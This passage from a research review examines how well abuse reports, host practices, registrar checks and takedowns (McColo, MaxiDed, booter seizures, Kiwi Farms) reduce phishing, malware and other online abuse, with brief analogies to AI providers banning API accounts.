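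Removal times also cover only the sites that someone has found. Moore and Clayton searched the web for odd phrases that recurred on fake escrow sites. A typical search turned up about ten sites, and the volunteers' list contained only two or three of them. Jhaveri and colleagues cite an estimate that 15 public malware lists together contained less than a fifth of the sites they should have included. Sites that nobody reports probably last longer, so published averages likely understate how long abusive sites stay up.

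### Experiments with abuse reports

A page that disappears after a report might have disappeared anyway, because the attacker moved on or the owner rebuilt the site. To measure the effect of reports, researchers need to compare reported sites with similar sites that nobody reported.

*Do Malware Reports Expedite Cleanup?* (Vasek and Moore, 2012) describes an experiment, run in autumn 2011, that tested the effect of abuse notices on websites spreading malware. People had reported the sites to StopBadware, a non-profit that fights malware. Within a day, 32% of the sites that received a detailed notice were clean, against 13% of those that received none. After 16 days the figures were 62% and 45%. The gap was about as wide after one day as after 16, so the notices seem to have had most of their effect on the first day.

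Notices with only a minimal description of the malware worked about as well as sending no notice. A second notice from another source did not help either. This suggests that reporters should spend time on the evidence before sending a notice, and that large numbers of brief automated complaints may achieve very little.

Çetin, Hanif Jhaveri and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding the role of sender reputation in abuse reporting and cleanup*, tested whether it matters who sends the report. They had a private list of websites infected by the Asprox botnet, so no one else had already sent complaints based on it. They randomly assigned 240 sites to receive a notice from an unknown individual with a Gmail address, from Delft University of Technology or from StopBadware, and left 246 sites unreported for comparison. The notices differed only in the sender's address and a link to advice on cleaning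 up. Each went to both the hosting provider and the site's owner.

Asprox changed its methods during the experiment, so the researchers analysed the two phases separately. The table compares the share of sites that were clean after 16 days in both experiments.

| Experiment | Reported | Not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Vasek and Moore, detailed notices | 62% | 45% |
| Çetin and colleagues, first phase | 65–81% | 35% |
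| Çetin and colleagues, second phase | 44–49% | 26% |

Detailed reports help, but many infected sites recover without one, and many reported sites stay infected. The first-phase groups were small, including only 17 unreported sites, so the second phase, with 229, is better evidence of the size of the effect. Notices in that phase raised the share of clean sites by about 20 percentage points.

The experiment may understate how often hosts intervened. The researchers generally counted a suspended website as still infected, because the malicious files might remain on the server. An abuse desk would normally consider a suspension a successful takedown, since visitors can no longer reach the files.

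The second phase was harder for hosts because the malicious content appeared only to visitors who followed the right link. Anyone who opened the file directly saw an ordinary error message. Çetin and colleagues think this made infections harder to verify, and that only the more competent hosts cleaned them up. Results varied widely by host. In the second phase, InMotion cleaned all 12 of its infected sites within 16 days, while the French company OVH cleaned about a fifth of its 29.

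Most of the effect probably came through the hosts rather than the site owners. Of the 240 notices to owners, 173 bounced, usually because the site had no abuse mailbox, while only one notice to a provider bounced. Few recipients opened the page of advice. Hosts that opened it were faster at first, but the difference was not statistically significant over the whole period. Owners who read it did no better than other owners.

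The sender's reputation made no significant difference. The Dutch host's records show that it did listen to certain senders, but those senders could harm it or had proved reliable. StopBadware's notices contained no threat and came from a new address that recipients had never dealt with. The experiment therefore shows only that a respectable name by itself adds little. About 80 sites per sender may also have been too few to detect a modest effect.

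Reports can also bypass the host. Google runs a service that alerts registered website owners when their site appears on one of its lists of dangerous pages. *Remedying Web Hijacking* (Li, Ho and colleagues, 2016) studied 760,935 hijackings that Google had identified between July 2014 and June 2015. When Google contacted the owner directly, cleanup was more than 50% more likely and infections were at least 62% shorter. The dataset is far larger than that of either experiment, but owners who register for such a service may be more attentive than others, which could explain some of the difference.

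### Cleaning a page and improving a host

A cleaned site can be hacked again. Moore and Clayton found in 2008 that 22% of hacked machines used for phishing hosted it again within 24 weeks. Çetin and colleagues did not track whether the sites they studied were reinfected. Reports would do more good than the individual removals suggest if hosts learned from them to fix the underlying weaknesses, or at least to respond faster next time.

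*Measuring the Impact of Sharing Abuse Data with Web Hosting Providers* (Vasek, Weeden and Moore, 2016) tested whether sending providers lists of malicious addresses on their networks improved cleanup. Between 2010 and 2015, StopBadware sent such lists to 41 hosting providers, covering 28,548 addresses in all. The researchers counted an address as clean if it left Google's list of dangerous sites and stayed off for three weeks, a stricter test than visiting the page once. They also paired each provider's network with a similar one in the same country that had received no list.

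The lists helped get the reported addresses cleaned up, but there was no overall evidence that providers became better at dealing with other malware afterwards. Thirteen networks improved, three got worse and 17 showed no clear change. The providers that dealt with the reported addresses fastest tended to improve, so the reports may have helped companies that were already willing to act.

The lack of a general improvement is more striking because all of the providers had asked for the data, so they were presumably more interested in abuse than most. But Vasek and colleagues describe the study as observational, and matched networks can differ in ways nobody has measured. The study can't rule out that reports improve some hosts in the long run, but it does suggest that anyone reporting abuse will have to keep doing so.

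It also found that the longer an address had been on Google's list before StopBadware reported it, the longer it took to clean afterwards. The kind of report that works on a new infection often fails on an old one, so the slowest removals may need a different approach. Vasek and colleagues complain that most efforts concentrate on new infections while old ones continue to do harm.

### What hosts find without a report

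A host that found abuse itself would not have to wait for a report. For *The Role of Web Hosting Providers in Detecting Compromised Websites* (2013), Canali, Balzarotti and Francillon rented space from 22 shared hosting companies, including 12 of the largest in the world, and attacked their own websites. They opened five accounts at each company and staged a different attack on each:

- stealing invented credit card numbers from a shop's database;
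- uploading a program that gives an intruder control of the site, and using it to add disabled malware code to the home page;
- installing a copy of a real phishing site for Bank of America, which simulated victims then visited four times an hour;
- running a program that behaved like part of a botnet and tried to contact its controller every hour;
- storing two well-known malicious files where no visitor could reach them.

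The researchers first checked that free security tools could block or detect four of the attacks, and that a simple firewall rule would stop the botnet program. They then repeated the attacks for 25 days without reporting them to anyone.

Only one company told its customer that anything was wrong, and after 17 days it reported only one of the two malicious files. Some companies blocked attacks, and 18 of the 22 stopped the botnet program from reaching its controller, but they never told their customers about the attempts. Blocking the connection protects other people from that program, but a customer who isn't told has no reason to look for the intruder. The researchers also tried six paid website-monitoring services, which did little better. The only clear alert came the day after the researchers had reported their own page to public blocklists.

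From the 25th day, the researchers sent the hosts daily complaints about the phishing site and the malicious files. Half of the companies never replied, and Canali and colleagues report that only 36% reacted. Most of those that replied did so by the next day, and they usually suspended the account or deleted the files. One company threatened to suspend the phishing site within hours but left it online for days. A few companies also acted on complaints about harmless pages.

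These results look much worse than those for phishing pages that the e-commerce company knew about, which were removed in about four hours. The hosts and years differed, and so did the people complaining. The company had a brand to protect and an established process for getting pages removed, while Canali and colleagues posed as ordinary internet users and gave up after five days. An abuse desk that responds well to professionals may still ignore a member of the public.

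The test is more than a decade old and doesn't directly show how well hosts detect abuse now, but more recent interviews show that many still don't look for it. This evidence suggests that the fast removals on record depended largely on outsiders who searched for abuse, documented it and kept asking hosts to remove it.

### When an attack lasts only hours

Most of these removal times are old, and newer figures can measure something different. In autumn 2024, the DNS Research Federation's *Abuse Mitigation* described a system that tracks about 10,000 reports of phishing, malware and scams a day. In its first phase, the system counted only action against the domain name, mostly by registrars. The share of reports that led to such action within 24 hours rose from about 3% in early September to just under 10% in early November.

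The new figure shows that registrars and the organisations above them dealt with only a small part of reported abuse within a day. It does not show that takedowns had become much rarer since 2007, when more than half of ordinary phishing pages disappeared within a day, because it leaves out everything that hosts removed. It also includes pages on hacked websites, where suspending the domain name would take the innocent owner's whole site offline.

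The DNS Research Federation also points out that most phishing and malware attacks last no more than 24 hours, and sometimes only two, before the attackers remove the evidence themselves. A short removal time may therefore mean that the attacker left, not that the host acted quickly. Cutting an abuse desk's response time from three days to one would not protect anyone from an attack that ends after two hours.

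Jhaveri and colleagues describe how browsers and other security products can warn people away from a page, or block it, before anyone takes it down. Google's list of dangerous sites, for example, also protects users of Apple's and Mozilla's browsers. Tests have found such warnings at least partly effective, though the lists are incomplete and sometimes out of date. Where the warnings work, a page can stay online and harm fewer people, so the number of hours until a takedown is an increasingly poor measure of harm.

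For a model API, the value of speed depends on whether the customer needs the model continuously. The dating-app network did, with its personas and their targets exchanging about 170,000 messages a day. Banning its accounts a day earlier could have prevented roughly that many messages, provided the studio had no other supply ready. A customer who wants one piece of malicious code needs the model only until the code is finished. Closing the account an hour later would prevent further requests, but the customer would still have the code, so refusing the request matters much more than banning the customer quickly.

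## Whether a provider's practices change how much abuse it carries

A quick takedown limits the harm from one abusive page, but a provider that removes such pages quickly can still have far more of them than its competitors. *Developing Security Reputation Metrics for Hosting Providers* ranked Dutch networks and found only a weak correlation (0.38) between how much abuse a network had for its size and how long the abuse stayed online. Premise 3 holds that a provider's practices affect the amount of abuse.

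### Why abuse counts mislead

A provider's abuse rate is the amount of abuse it carries relative to its size. Researchers need it because a host with a million websites will have more hacked sites than a host with a thousand, even if both take the same care. But the rate depends on how they measure size.

| | Host A | Host B |
|---|---|---|
| Main product | Shared hosting | Dedicated servers |
| IP addresses | 1,000 | 20,000 |
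| Domain names | 200,000 | 20,000 |
| Phishing sites | 100 | 40 |
| Phishing sites per 1,000 addresses | 100 | 2 |
| Phishing sites per 10,000 domain names | 5 | 20 |

Host A has more phishing sites than Host B in total and 50 times as many per address, but Host B has four times as many per domain name. The rankings differ because Host A puts about 200 domain names on each address and Host B puts one. Even the rate per domain name doesn't show which company is more careful, since Host B's customers might run software that attackers often target.

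Real rankings have the same problem. When the Dutch police asked which hosts in the country were the worst, the researchers measured a network's size in three ways: the number of addresses it had, the number of those that served websites, and the number of domain names. Of the 20 networks that ranked worst on the three measures combined, only 7 were among the worst 20 on every measure.

Dividing abuse counts by a host's size also assumes that abuse grows in proportion to size. In the data for *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?*, a host with ten times as many addresses had only about 3.3 times as much phishing on average. The larger host would therefore have about a third as much phishing per address, even if it did no more to prevent abuse.

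### How much size and type of hosting explain

That study used a statistical model instead of simple division. It counted the domain names that appeared on a large phishing list in 2015 and matched each to one of 45,358 hosting providers. The average was 2.8 per provider, but most providers had none and one had 11,455.

Their model is a Poisson regression, a standard method for analysing counts. It predicts the number of phishing domains at a provider from four structural factors:

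ln(expected count) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + b₃x₃ + b₄x₄

The first three factors are the logarithms of the number of addresses assigned to the provider, the number that serve websites, and the number of domain names. The fourth, x₄, is the percentage of domain names on shared addresses. The researchers estimated the b values from the data. Because the left side is a logarithm, a change in any factor multiplies the expected count. For example, b₄ was 0.027, so if two providers are the same size but one has ten percentage points more of its domain names on shared addresses, the model predicts exp(0.27), or about 1.3 times, as much phishing at that provider.

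The number of assigned addresses explained only 22% of the variation in phishing counts. This rose to 65% after adding the number of addresses that serve websites, 83% after adding the number of domain names, and 84% after adding the share of domains on shared addresses. The researchers concluded that phishing was mostly an industry-wide problem (a "bad harvest") and that a few bad hosts ("rotten apples") contributed surprisingly little. They thought careless or criminal hosts might matter more for other kinds of abuse, such as long-running botnet control servers.

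More recent work also finds phishing at ordinary hosts. *Characterizing the Networks Sending Enterprise Phishing Emails* (2024) reports that about two thirds of the networks with the highest concentrations of phishing email provided hosting. Many were legitimate companies that probably did not know what their customers were doing. *TLS Certificate and Domain Feature Analysis of Phishing Domains* (2026) reports no clear difference in Denmark between the hosts of phishing sites and those of other sites. Neither result shows whether a host could have reduced its phishing by trying harder.

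### Similar hosts with different prices

Some possible causes of phishing were impractical to measure at 45,358 companies, so the researchers randomly chose 105 providers and matched each with the provider most similar to it on the four structural factors. The 105 pairs contained 206 different companies. Within each pair, the researchers compared the popularity of the websites, how long the companies had been in business, the share of sites using WordPress (a popular program for running websites) and the price of the cheapest hosting plan.

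Providers with more popular websites or more WordPress sites had more phishing, and providers that charged more had less. Each extra dollar in annual price was associated with about 0.7% less phishing, so a provider that charged $50 more a year would have about 30% less. Together, the additional factors explained 77% of the variation that remained.

The finding on price is fragile. Many prices were missing, which left 82 observations. The relationship appeared only after the researchers allowed for differences between countries. The published fit statistics imply that the model estimated 71 quantities from those 82 observations, mostly separate baselines for each pair and country. A model with that many estimated quantities can closely fit almost any data of this size, so the 77% is weak evidence. A second phishing list gave a similar result on price, but it covered the same companies.

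Even if the relationship is real, its cause is unclear. An expensive host may spend more on security, or it may attract customers who look after their websites better. Only the first explanation would support premise 3.

### Why the 84% does not make effort useless

Hosts differ so much in size that even a large effect of security efforts would explain little of the variation in abuse between them. *Rotten Apples or Bad Harvest?* is therefore wrong to infer from the large share explained by structure that these efforts have only a minor impact.

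Suppose that a host's phishing grows in proportion to the number of domain names it hosts, and that hosts vary in size as much as they did in the study. Suppose also that half of the hosts, regardless of size, are careless, and that carelessness quadruples their phishing. Size would still account for about 90% of the variation in phishing on a logarithmic scale, even though every careless host could cut its phishing by three quarters by taking more care.

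A precaution that every host takes would explain none of the variation between hosts, however much phishing it prevented. The researchers also never measured hosts' effort directly. The effects of effort were mixed in with attackers' choices and errors in the data, and some may have been counted as effects of the structural factors. The study is good evidence that raw counts cannot identify careless hosts, but it cannot show how much abuse a careful host prevents.

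### What patching seems to change

In *Herding Vulnerable Cats*, several of the same researchers later tried to measure how much effort hosts put into security. They could not see hosts' security budgets or staff numbers, so they checked 442,684 websites at 1,259 shared hosting providers for 15 signs of effort. These included whether server software was up to date and whether the site protected its cookies, the small files that can keep a visitor logged in.

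Sites that used WordPress or similar programs were more at risk of phishing whether or not the software was up to date. Comparing phishing with one indicator at a time was therefore misleading. Hosts with more outdated copies of these programs seemed to have more phishing, but the relationship reversed when the researchers also counted all the sites that used them.

The researchers therefore used factor analysis, which finds groups of indicators that tend to rise and fall together and treats each group as a sign of something unobserved, in this case security effort. Someone who hides a program's version number from attackers, for instance, probably takes other precautions that an outsider can't see. The indicators formed four groups.

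| Kind of effort | Typical indicators | Variation between sites explained by their host | Predicted phishing at the worst tenth of hosts, compared with the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content security | Limits on what a page may load | 8% | Less than 1.5 times |
| Webmaster security | Protected cookies | 7% | More than 2 times |
| Web infrastructure security | Up-to-date web servers and secure connections | 27% | No significant difference |
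| Web application security | Up-to-date WordPress and control panels | 20% | More than 4 times |

The third column is a rough measure of a host's influence over its customers' security. Many customers keep the setting they started with, even when they can change it. At nine hosts, 80% of the sampled sites had the same cookie protection. Two of the three hosts that answered the researchers' questions said they sometimes turned this protection on for customers.

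The fourfold difference is the model's estimate for hosts of the same size that are otherwise typical. Adding all four kinds of effort to the model raised the share of variation in phishing that it explained from 71% to only 76%. A practice can therefore be associated with a large difference in abuse while adding little to the variation explained.

However, the figure probably exaggerates the effect of patching (keeping software up to date). The researchers gave sites without WordPress or similar software a higher security score than sites with an up-to-date version. A host whose customers run very simple sites would therefore score well without any effort, and would probably have less phishing for the same reason. Careful customers may also choose careful hosts. Web application security alone explained almost none of the variation in malware.

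The study is observational, so it can't separate these explanations. It is also about prevention through patching, which makes it harder to break into an honest customer's website but doesn't stop a criminal who rents a server. The researchers did not measure how abuse desks handled reports, so the fourfold difference is not evidence that faster takedowns reduce abuse.

### Checks before a sale

Better evidence about criminals who sign up as customers comes from domain name registrars. *INFERMAL* (Nosyk, Korczyński and colleagues, 2025) examined 14,474 domain names that criminals had registered for phishing through 31 registrars. Checking a customer's email address or phone number before the sale was associated with 70% fewer malicious registrations. Restrictions on who could register a name were associated with 63% fewer, and APIs that let customers create accounts or register names automatically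 were associated with five times as many.

The speed of removal made almost no difference to how much abuse a registrar carried. A malicious domain name typically lasted about an hour after appearing on a blocklist, and the researchers suggest that even a short attack can pay for itself. Slow removal may therefore increase the number of victims without making a registrar much more attractive to criminals.

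The researchers did not adjust these figures for each registrar's number of legitimate customers, so some differences may reflect registrars' size. They also included only names suspended within a month, which left out the slowest removals. A second analysis compared the malicious names with ordinary registrations, sampled according to registrars' market shares. Restrictions were still associated with 19% lower odds that a name was malicious, and removal speed again had no clear effect.

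Premise 3 is therefore better supported for prevention than for takedown. Companies that make their services harder to exploit seem to carry less abuse, but there is little evidence that removing abuse faster keeps new abusers away. For an AI provider, the closest equivalents of patching and sign-up checks are refusing harmful requests, helping customers protect their API keys and checking who new customers are. A provider that only bans accounts faster has little reason to expect many fewer abusers to try.

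### Publishing how providers compare

Customers can compare the prices of hosting plans, but they can't see how secure each host is. A host that spends more on security may therefore gain no customers from it.

Security reputation metrics compare a provider's security with that of similar companies, using either the amount of abuse relative to the provider's size or the time taken to remove it. Publishing them should allow customers to avoid careless providers, and help police and regulators decide which companies to press. *Security Reputation Metrics* (Korczyński and Noroozian, 2023) gives an example from the Netherlands, where comparisons of how many customers had infected computers encouraged internet access providers to subscribe to data on infections and deal with the infected machines.

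Experimental evidence also suggests that publicity can reduce spam. In a randomised experiment with 7,919 American organisations, He, Lee and colleagues (*How Would Information Disclosure Influence Organizations’ Outbound Spam Volume?*, 2016) prepared reports comparing each organisation's outbound spam with that of its industry peers, and shared them either privately or publicly. Public reports reduced spam from the organisations that had originally sent the most.

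This conflicts with the experiment that Jhaveri and colleagues described, in which publicity reduced spam overall but had no effect on the worst offenders. The result also may not apply to a hosting company, which would have to deal with its customers' machines as well as its own.

Published figures can also be unfair or easy to manipulate. Korczyński and Noroozian warn that readers can't tell from the figures whether a provider is careless or criminal, and that criminals can coordinate to distort them. For example, the Dutch host that diverted copyright complaints to its customers' own websites would have done better in a ranking based on complaints.

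### Legal compliance at Dutch hosts

Governments can also require better practices, as the European Union does in the Digital Services Act. In a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, *Evaluation of Anti-Abuse Strategies Among Hosting Providers*, Niu (2025) examined whether the law had reduced malicious activity at Dutch hosts. Niu used Spamhaus data from January 2023 to April 2024 to calculate the percentage of each host's addresses that showed signs of malware.

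Niu first compared the trend before and after the law took effect in February 2024, and found no significant change. But Niu had at most three monthly readings from after that date, and notes that the method is most reliable with at least twelve on each side. Hosts may also have needed more time to change their procedures, or may have started before the deadline.

The second analysis compared 71 hosts with one another. Niu read their websites, terms and public reports, and scored each host by the share of applicable requirements it appeared to meet. The requirements included having a contact point and a way to report illegal content. Most hosts scored between 0.3 and 0.6.

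Hosts with higher scores tended to have less malicious activity. Niu's estimates imply that about 0.39% of addresses would be malicious at a host scoring 0.3, compared with 0.23% at one scoring 0.6. With only 71 hosts, however, a difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.23), so the study can't show whether the law is useful.

The scores were also a poor measure of what abuse desks did, because a host can publish a good reporting form and ignore the complaints it receives, or act on every credible complaint despite having an incomplete website. Niu suggests regulators judge hosts more by results, such as how much abuse they carry and how quickly they respond.

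### What outsiders need to count

Researchers can judge providers by results only if outsiders can find and count abuse at every provider, including those that refuse to cooperate. They can do this for phishing because the pages are public. They also need a way to measure each provider's size without relying on its own figures. The phishing studies used records of domain name lookups, which show the addresses each name points to.

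An incomplete count of abuse can still support a fair comparison between hosts if it misses about the same proportion at each one. In the data for the Dutch police, 93% of the abusive combinations of domain name and address appeared on only one of eight lists, so each list missed a great deal. Numbers that providers compile themselves, such as the number of accounts an AI company bans, would not support a fair comparison, because a company that searches harder for misuse will find more of it.

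## Whether removed abusers stop or move elsewhere

A provider can lower its own abuse rate without reducing abuse overall, because the people it turns away may go to a competitor. Registrars that checked customers before a sale had far fewer malicious registrations, for example, but the criminals may have bought their domains elsewhere. Premise 4 is that removed abusers do not continue at the same level. To test it, researchers have to follow abusers after a takedown or measure total abuse across many providers.

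### What abusers do after a takedown

For *Taking Down Websites to Prevent Crime* (2016), Hutchings, Clayton and Anderson interviewed 24 people who request or carry out takedowns. The interviewees worked for takedown companies, service providers, organisations that phishers imitate and the British police, and had dealt with about 1.3 million websites between them. Nearly all of them compared the work to whack-a-mole, but they said abusers respond to takedowns in several ways.

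Sometimes an attacker puts a phishing page back on the same hacked website after a takedown. One takedown company said 10% to 15% of phishing sites reappeared in the same place within a week. A hosting company that told customers how to fix the security weakness before it restored their sites rarely had this problem.

More often the page moves to another host or another hacked site, sometimes within minutes if it is a phishing page. Some attackers choose hosts that are slow to respond. A malicious customer can also open a new account at the same host under another name, as the buyers with stolen credit cards do. The host then sees a new customer, so its count of closed accounts can keep rising while the number of people behind them stays the same.

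Abusers can also change their methods. Some phishing pages appear only to visitors from certain countries, or only the first time someone opens the link, so that an abuse desk checking the report sees nothing wrong. Estimates of how often attackers used such methods ranged from under 5% to 25% of cases. One interviewee said single-use links were rare because they did not work well for attackers. Evading a takedown can therefore mean reaching fewer victims.

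Other abusers change targets. Two takedown companies found that phishers eventually stopped imitating a well-defended brand and switched to another, which helps the company paying for the takedowns more than it helps the public. Some abusers give up, but a host can't tell whether a customer it no longer sees has quit or moved.

Whether a takedown succeeds depends on how success is defined. One police officer suggested judging takedowns by whether malicious websites left British hosts. By that measure, a phishing site that moved abroad and kept deceiving the same British victims would count as a success.

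### How much abuse a takedown prevents when most abusers return

Suppose providers remove 1,000 abusers who would otherwise have been active on each of the next 100 days, for a total of 100,000 abuse-days. If 300 give up and 700 return after 10 days, those 700 are active for 90 days each, or 63,000 abuse-days in total. The removals prevent 37% of the abuse, even though 70% of the abusers return.

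More generally,

share prevented = 1 − r × a × (1 − d/T),

where r is the share of abusers who return, a is their activity after returning compared with before, d is the number of days they are away, and T is the length of the period.

| What happens after 1,000 removals | Abuse-days out of 100,000 | Share prevented |
|---|---|---|
| All return after 1 day | 99,000 | 1% |
| All return after 10 days | 90,000 | 10% |
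| 700 return after 10 days | 63,000 | 37% |
| 700 return after 10 days and are half as active | 31,500 | 69% |

The formula applies only if providers remove each abuser once. An abuser who returns after every removal is active for L/(L + d) of the time, where L is how many days each new account or server lasts and d is how many days the abuser needs to return. If both take 10 days, the abuser is active half the time. If the abuser can return in one day instead, that rises to 91%. The provider would have to remove each new account after one day to bring it back down to half.

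These calculations treat all abusers as equally active, but those who quit may have been the least active. If the 300 who quit had committed only 5% of the abuse, the removals would have prevented 14.5% of it instead of 37%. The calculations also leave out newcomers who take over a removed abuser's business. The total amount of abuse is therefore better evidence than the number of abusers who return.

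### The disconnection of McColo

Customers of McColo, a California hosting company, ran botnet controllers, fake pharmacies and sites with images of child sexual abuse. Complaints to the company achieved little. In November 2008 the Washington Post showed its findings to the two carriers that connected McColo to the internet, and both cut it off. The botnets controlled from its servers had been sending more than 75% of the world's spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels bounce back* (2008).

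Spam fell immediately after McColo was disconnected. Spamhaus measured a drop of about 60% in attempts to deliver it, while others reported drops of 5% to 90%. Spamhaus thought the low figures came from companies that counted only the spam their blocklists had let through. When McColo got back online for a few hours through another carrier, its botnets started sending spam again, which is strong evidence that the disconnection caused the drop.

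Recipients may have noticed less of a change than the 60% suggests. *How much did shutting down McColo help?* (Clayton, 2009) examined email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. One of the provider's simplest filters, which rejected messages to addresses that did not exist, discarded up to 900,000 emails on some days before the disconnection and about 50,000 a day afterward. The provider had therefore already been easily blocking much of the spam that disappeared.

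The disconnection did not put the spammers out of business, because the computers in the botnets were still infected and the operators needed only new controllers. Two large botnets, Rustock and Srizbi, revived within weeks. Spam had returned to its old level by the second half of March 2009, four months after the disconnection, according to Google figures in Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009). If spam fell by 60% and then recovered at a steady rate over those four months, the disconnection prevented about five weeks' worth of spam, which is a lot for a decision by two companies.

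### MaxiDed and the servers it did not own

Two carriers could cut McColo off because it ran its own network. Later bulletproof hosts avoided this by renting servers from legitimate companies. The most detailed evidence comes from records that Dutch police obtained when they and Thai police shut down one such host, MaxiDed, in May 2018. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders et al., 2019) analysed more than seven years of MaxiDed's orders, prices and payments.

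MaxiDed ran an online shop in which 14 outside merchants offered servers from legitimate hosts, and it had no IP addresses of its own. A merchant typically copied an offer from a host's website, raised the price and ticked boxes to show which kinds of abuse the customer could commit. When a customer paid, MaxiDed kept 20%, and the merchant rented the server from the legitimate host and passed it on. The customer dealt with MaxiDed and did not know the merchant existed.

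The legitimate host often did not know it was dealing with a reseller either. As far as Noroozian and colleagues could tell, most merchants had no reseller agreement and bought servers as ordinary retail customers. They checked the WHOIS records of servers at 22 reputable hosts. Only 24% showed that the host had passed the address to another company, and none named MaxiDed. An abuse desk at one of these hosts could shut down a server but had little chance of discovering the business behind it.

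MaxiDed's merchants used 394 legitimate hosts. Fifteen of these supplied half of the servers sold for abuse, but if those fifteen had come under pressure, the merchants could have switched to hundreds of others. The merchants also had far more to sell than customers wanted, since only about a fifth of the 14,931 offers that explicitly allowed abuse ever found a buyer.

Customers paid in advance and got no refund if the legitimate host shut the server down. The table groups the offers by the riskiest activity they allowed.

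| Riskiest activity allowed | Median monthly price | Median rental period | Shut down early | Median days lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No abuse | $50 | 91 days | 16% | 10 |
| Pirated files, streaming and adult content | $67 | 92 days | 18% | 23 |
| Anonymous connections and file-sharing servers | $55 | 90 days | 23% | 28 |
| Link spam, gambling and illegal pharmacies | $108 | 61 days | 20% | 13 |
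| Scanning other people's machines | $164 | 46 days | 15% | 3 |
| Faking the sender's address, usually for denial-of-service attacks | $174 | 31 days | 19% | 6 |

The customers most likely to attract complaints rented for shorter periods, which limited their losses from a shutdown. Based on these medians, an early shutdown cost a customer about $50 or less in prepaid rent, and most servers were never shut down early, so takedowns at this rate are a small business expense. Blocklists added little to the risk of a shutdown. MaxiDed's customers used 985 addresses in 2016, and none of the four lists with figures for that year flagged more than 85 of them.

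Permission to commit abuse was also cheaper than researchers had expected. The median price with permission was 40% higher for virtual servers and 54% higher for dedicated ones than for similar servers without it. MaxiDed took in $3.4 million in total, but its profit was only about $280,000 before staff and office costs, and it lost money in 2017 and 2018. Noroozian and colleagues therefore suggest that even a modest rise in costs might make such a business unsustainable.

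That is plausible for MaxiDed but less so for its most profitable customers. MaxiDed's owners also ran DepFile, a file-sharing service that became a major hub for child sexual abuse material. DepFile made about $4.4 million and left $399,000 in MaxiDed server bills unpaid. It could have paid ten times that amount and still made money. Higher prices would probably drive out people for whom abuse is barely worthwhile, but a business like DepFile could afford to pay them.

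The other ways to disrupt MaxiDed were harder to use. Two merchants supplied 89% of the offers that allowed abuse, so stopping them would have done great damage, but outsiders could not identify them. When PayPal became difficult for MaxiDed to use in 2015, MaxiDed was already taking bitcoin, and it later added eight more cryptocurrencies. Police eventually arrested two men, allegedly the owner and an administrator, and seized the servers, but the merchants could still move to another marketplace.

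Governments have since tried sanctions, which forbid companies in the sanctioning country to do business with a host. The United States sanctioned Aeza Group, a Russian bulletproof host, in July 2025. In November it sanctioned Hypercore, a British company, alleging that Aeza had used the company as a front to move its network after the first sanctions. Aeza had apparently begun to rebrand within five months. Without figures for its customers, or for the abuse on its network before and after the sanctions, it is unclear how much of the business survived.

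### Takedowns of DDoS-for-hire services

Websites known as booters sell denial-of-service attacks for a few dollars a month. Many of their customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game. Police have repeatedly shut down groups of booters, and researchers can count the attacks before and after each shutdown.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) identified victims using decoy machines that attackers try to recruit into their attacks. It estimated how many attacks to expect each week from the long-term trend and the season, then looked for periods that fell well below this estimate. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) used four sets of attack data to study a larger operation. The last column of the table multiplies the size of each drop by its duration.

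| Event | Drop in attacks | Duration | Weeks' worth of attacks prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2016: a large hacking forum closes its booter section | 30% | 13 weeks | 3.9 |
| April 2018: police shut down Webstresser, a large booter | 21% | 3 weeks | 0.6 |
| December 2018: the FBI seizes 15 domain names and announces three arrests | 32% | 10 weeks | 3.2 |
| December 2022: police seize the domain names of 48 booters | 20–40% | At most 6 weeks | At most 2.4 |
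| May 2023: police seize the domain names of 11 booters | No clear drop | – | – |

The drops in attacks are more certain than their causes. Collier and colleagues looked for drops first and then matched them to events, so some of the matches may be coincidences. Two drops coincided with the sentencing of criminals, but other sentences had no visible effect. The differences between countries are more convincing. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks fell significantly in the United States and Germany but not in Russia. Attacks in the Netherlands, whose police had led the operation, more than doubled, presumably in revenge.

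Attacks often decline around Christmas anyway, which makes the December figures harder to interpret. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Santanna and colleagues, 2019) also found only a temporary reduction after the 2018 takedown. Vu and colleagues treat the measured drop in 2022 as an upper limit on the effect of the seizures.

Their study is especially useful because it tracked individual booters as well as total attacks. Of the 48 booters seized in December 2022, 23 never came back. The other 25 returned under new domain names, half of them within 19 hours, but the new sites attracted 80% to 90% fewer visits than the old ones had.

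The total number of attacks recovered within about six weeks, although the operation was a great success judged by the seized businesses alone. Two major booters, which by their own figures carried out over half of all attacks, had survived, and new small ones opened. Many customers also knew of other sites, and about a quarter of the IP addresses used to visit a seized site were also used to visit at least one other.

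The second wave, in May 2023, hit 11 booters, nine of which had already lost a domain name in December. All 11 returned, typically within two days. After buying a new domain name, the typical booter took two hours to get back online, compared with eight hours in the first wave.

The longest-lasting effect in the table came from closing a section of a forum, which made it harder for sellers to advertise and for buyers to find them. Cutting off a payment method can also separate sellers from buyers. Collier and colleagues cite a study of vDOS, a large booter, in which only 11% of the customers who had paid through PayPal switched to bitcoin when PayPal became unavailable. vDOS probably still made a profit until police arrested its operators.

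From December 2017 to June 2018, British police also bought search advertisements warning people who looked for booters that denial-of-service attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing during those months, while attacks on American targets kept rising. The effect faded soon after the advertisements ended.

### The removal of Kiwi Farms

Kiwi Farms is a forum whose members have harassed people online and at their homes. After a public campaign, Cloudflare stopped protecting it from denial-of-service attacks on 3 September 2022, and several other companies, including large carriers, then refused to serve it. *No Easy Way Out* (Vu, Hutchings and Anderson, 2023) tracks the forum's activity through the end of 2022.

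Kiwi Farms went completely offline for about a week in September and again in October. While it was down, much of the discussion moved to a Telegram channel, and at times the forum and the channel together were busier than the forum had been before. Discussion did not shift significantly to the main rival forum. Members returned once Kiwi Farms was back, but it had roughly half as many posts and active users as before.

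The researchers report that 87% of casual users left, while about half of the most active members stayed. The 87% probably overstates the effect, because it covers everyone who had posted since 2013, and many of them must have left years earlier. The members who stayed posted almost as often as before. Nearly 1,500 new users also joined, and for the first few weeks their posts were more hostile than those of the old members. The publicity may have attracted some of them, since searches for the forum rose sevenfold when Cloudflare dropped it.

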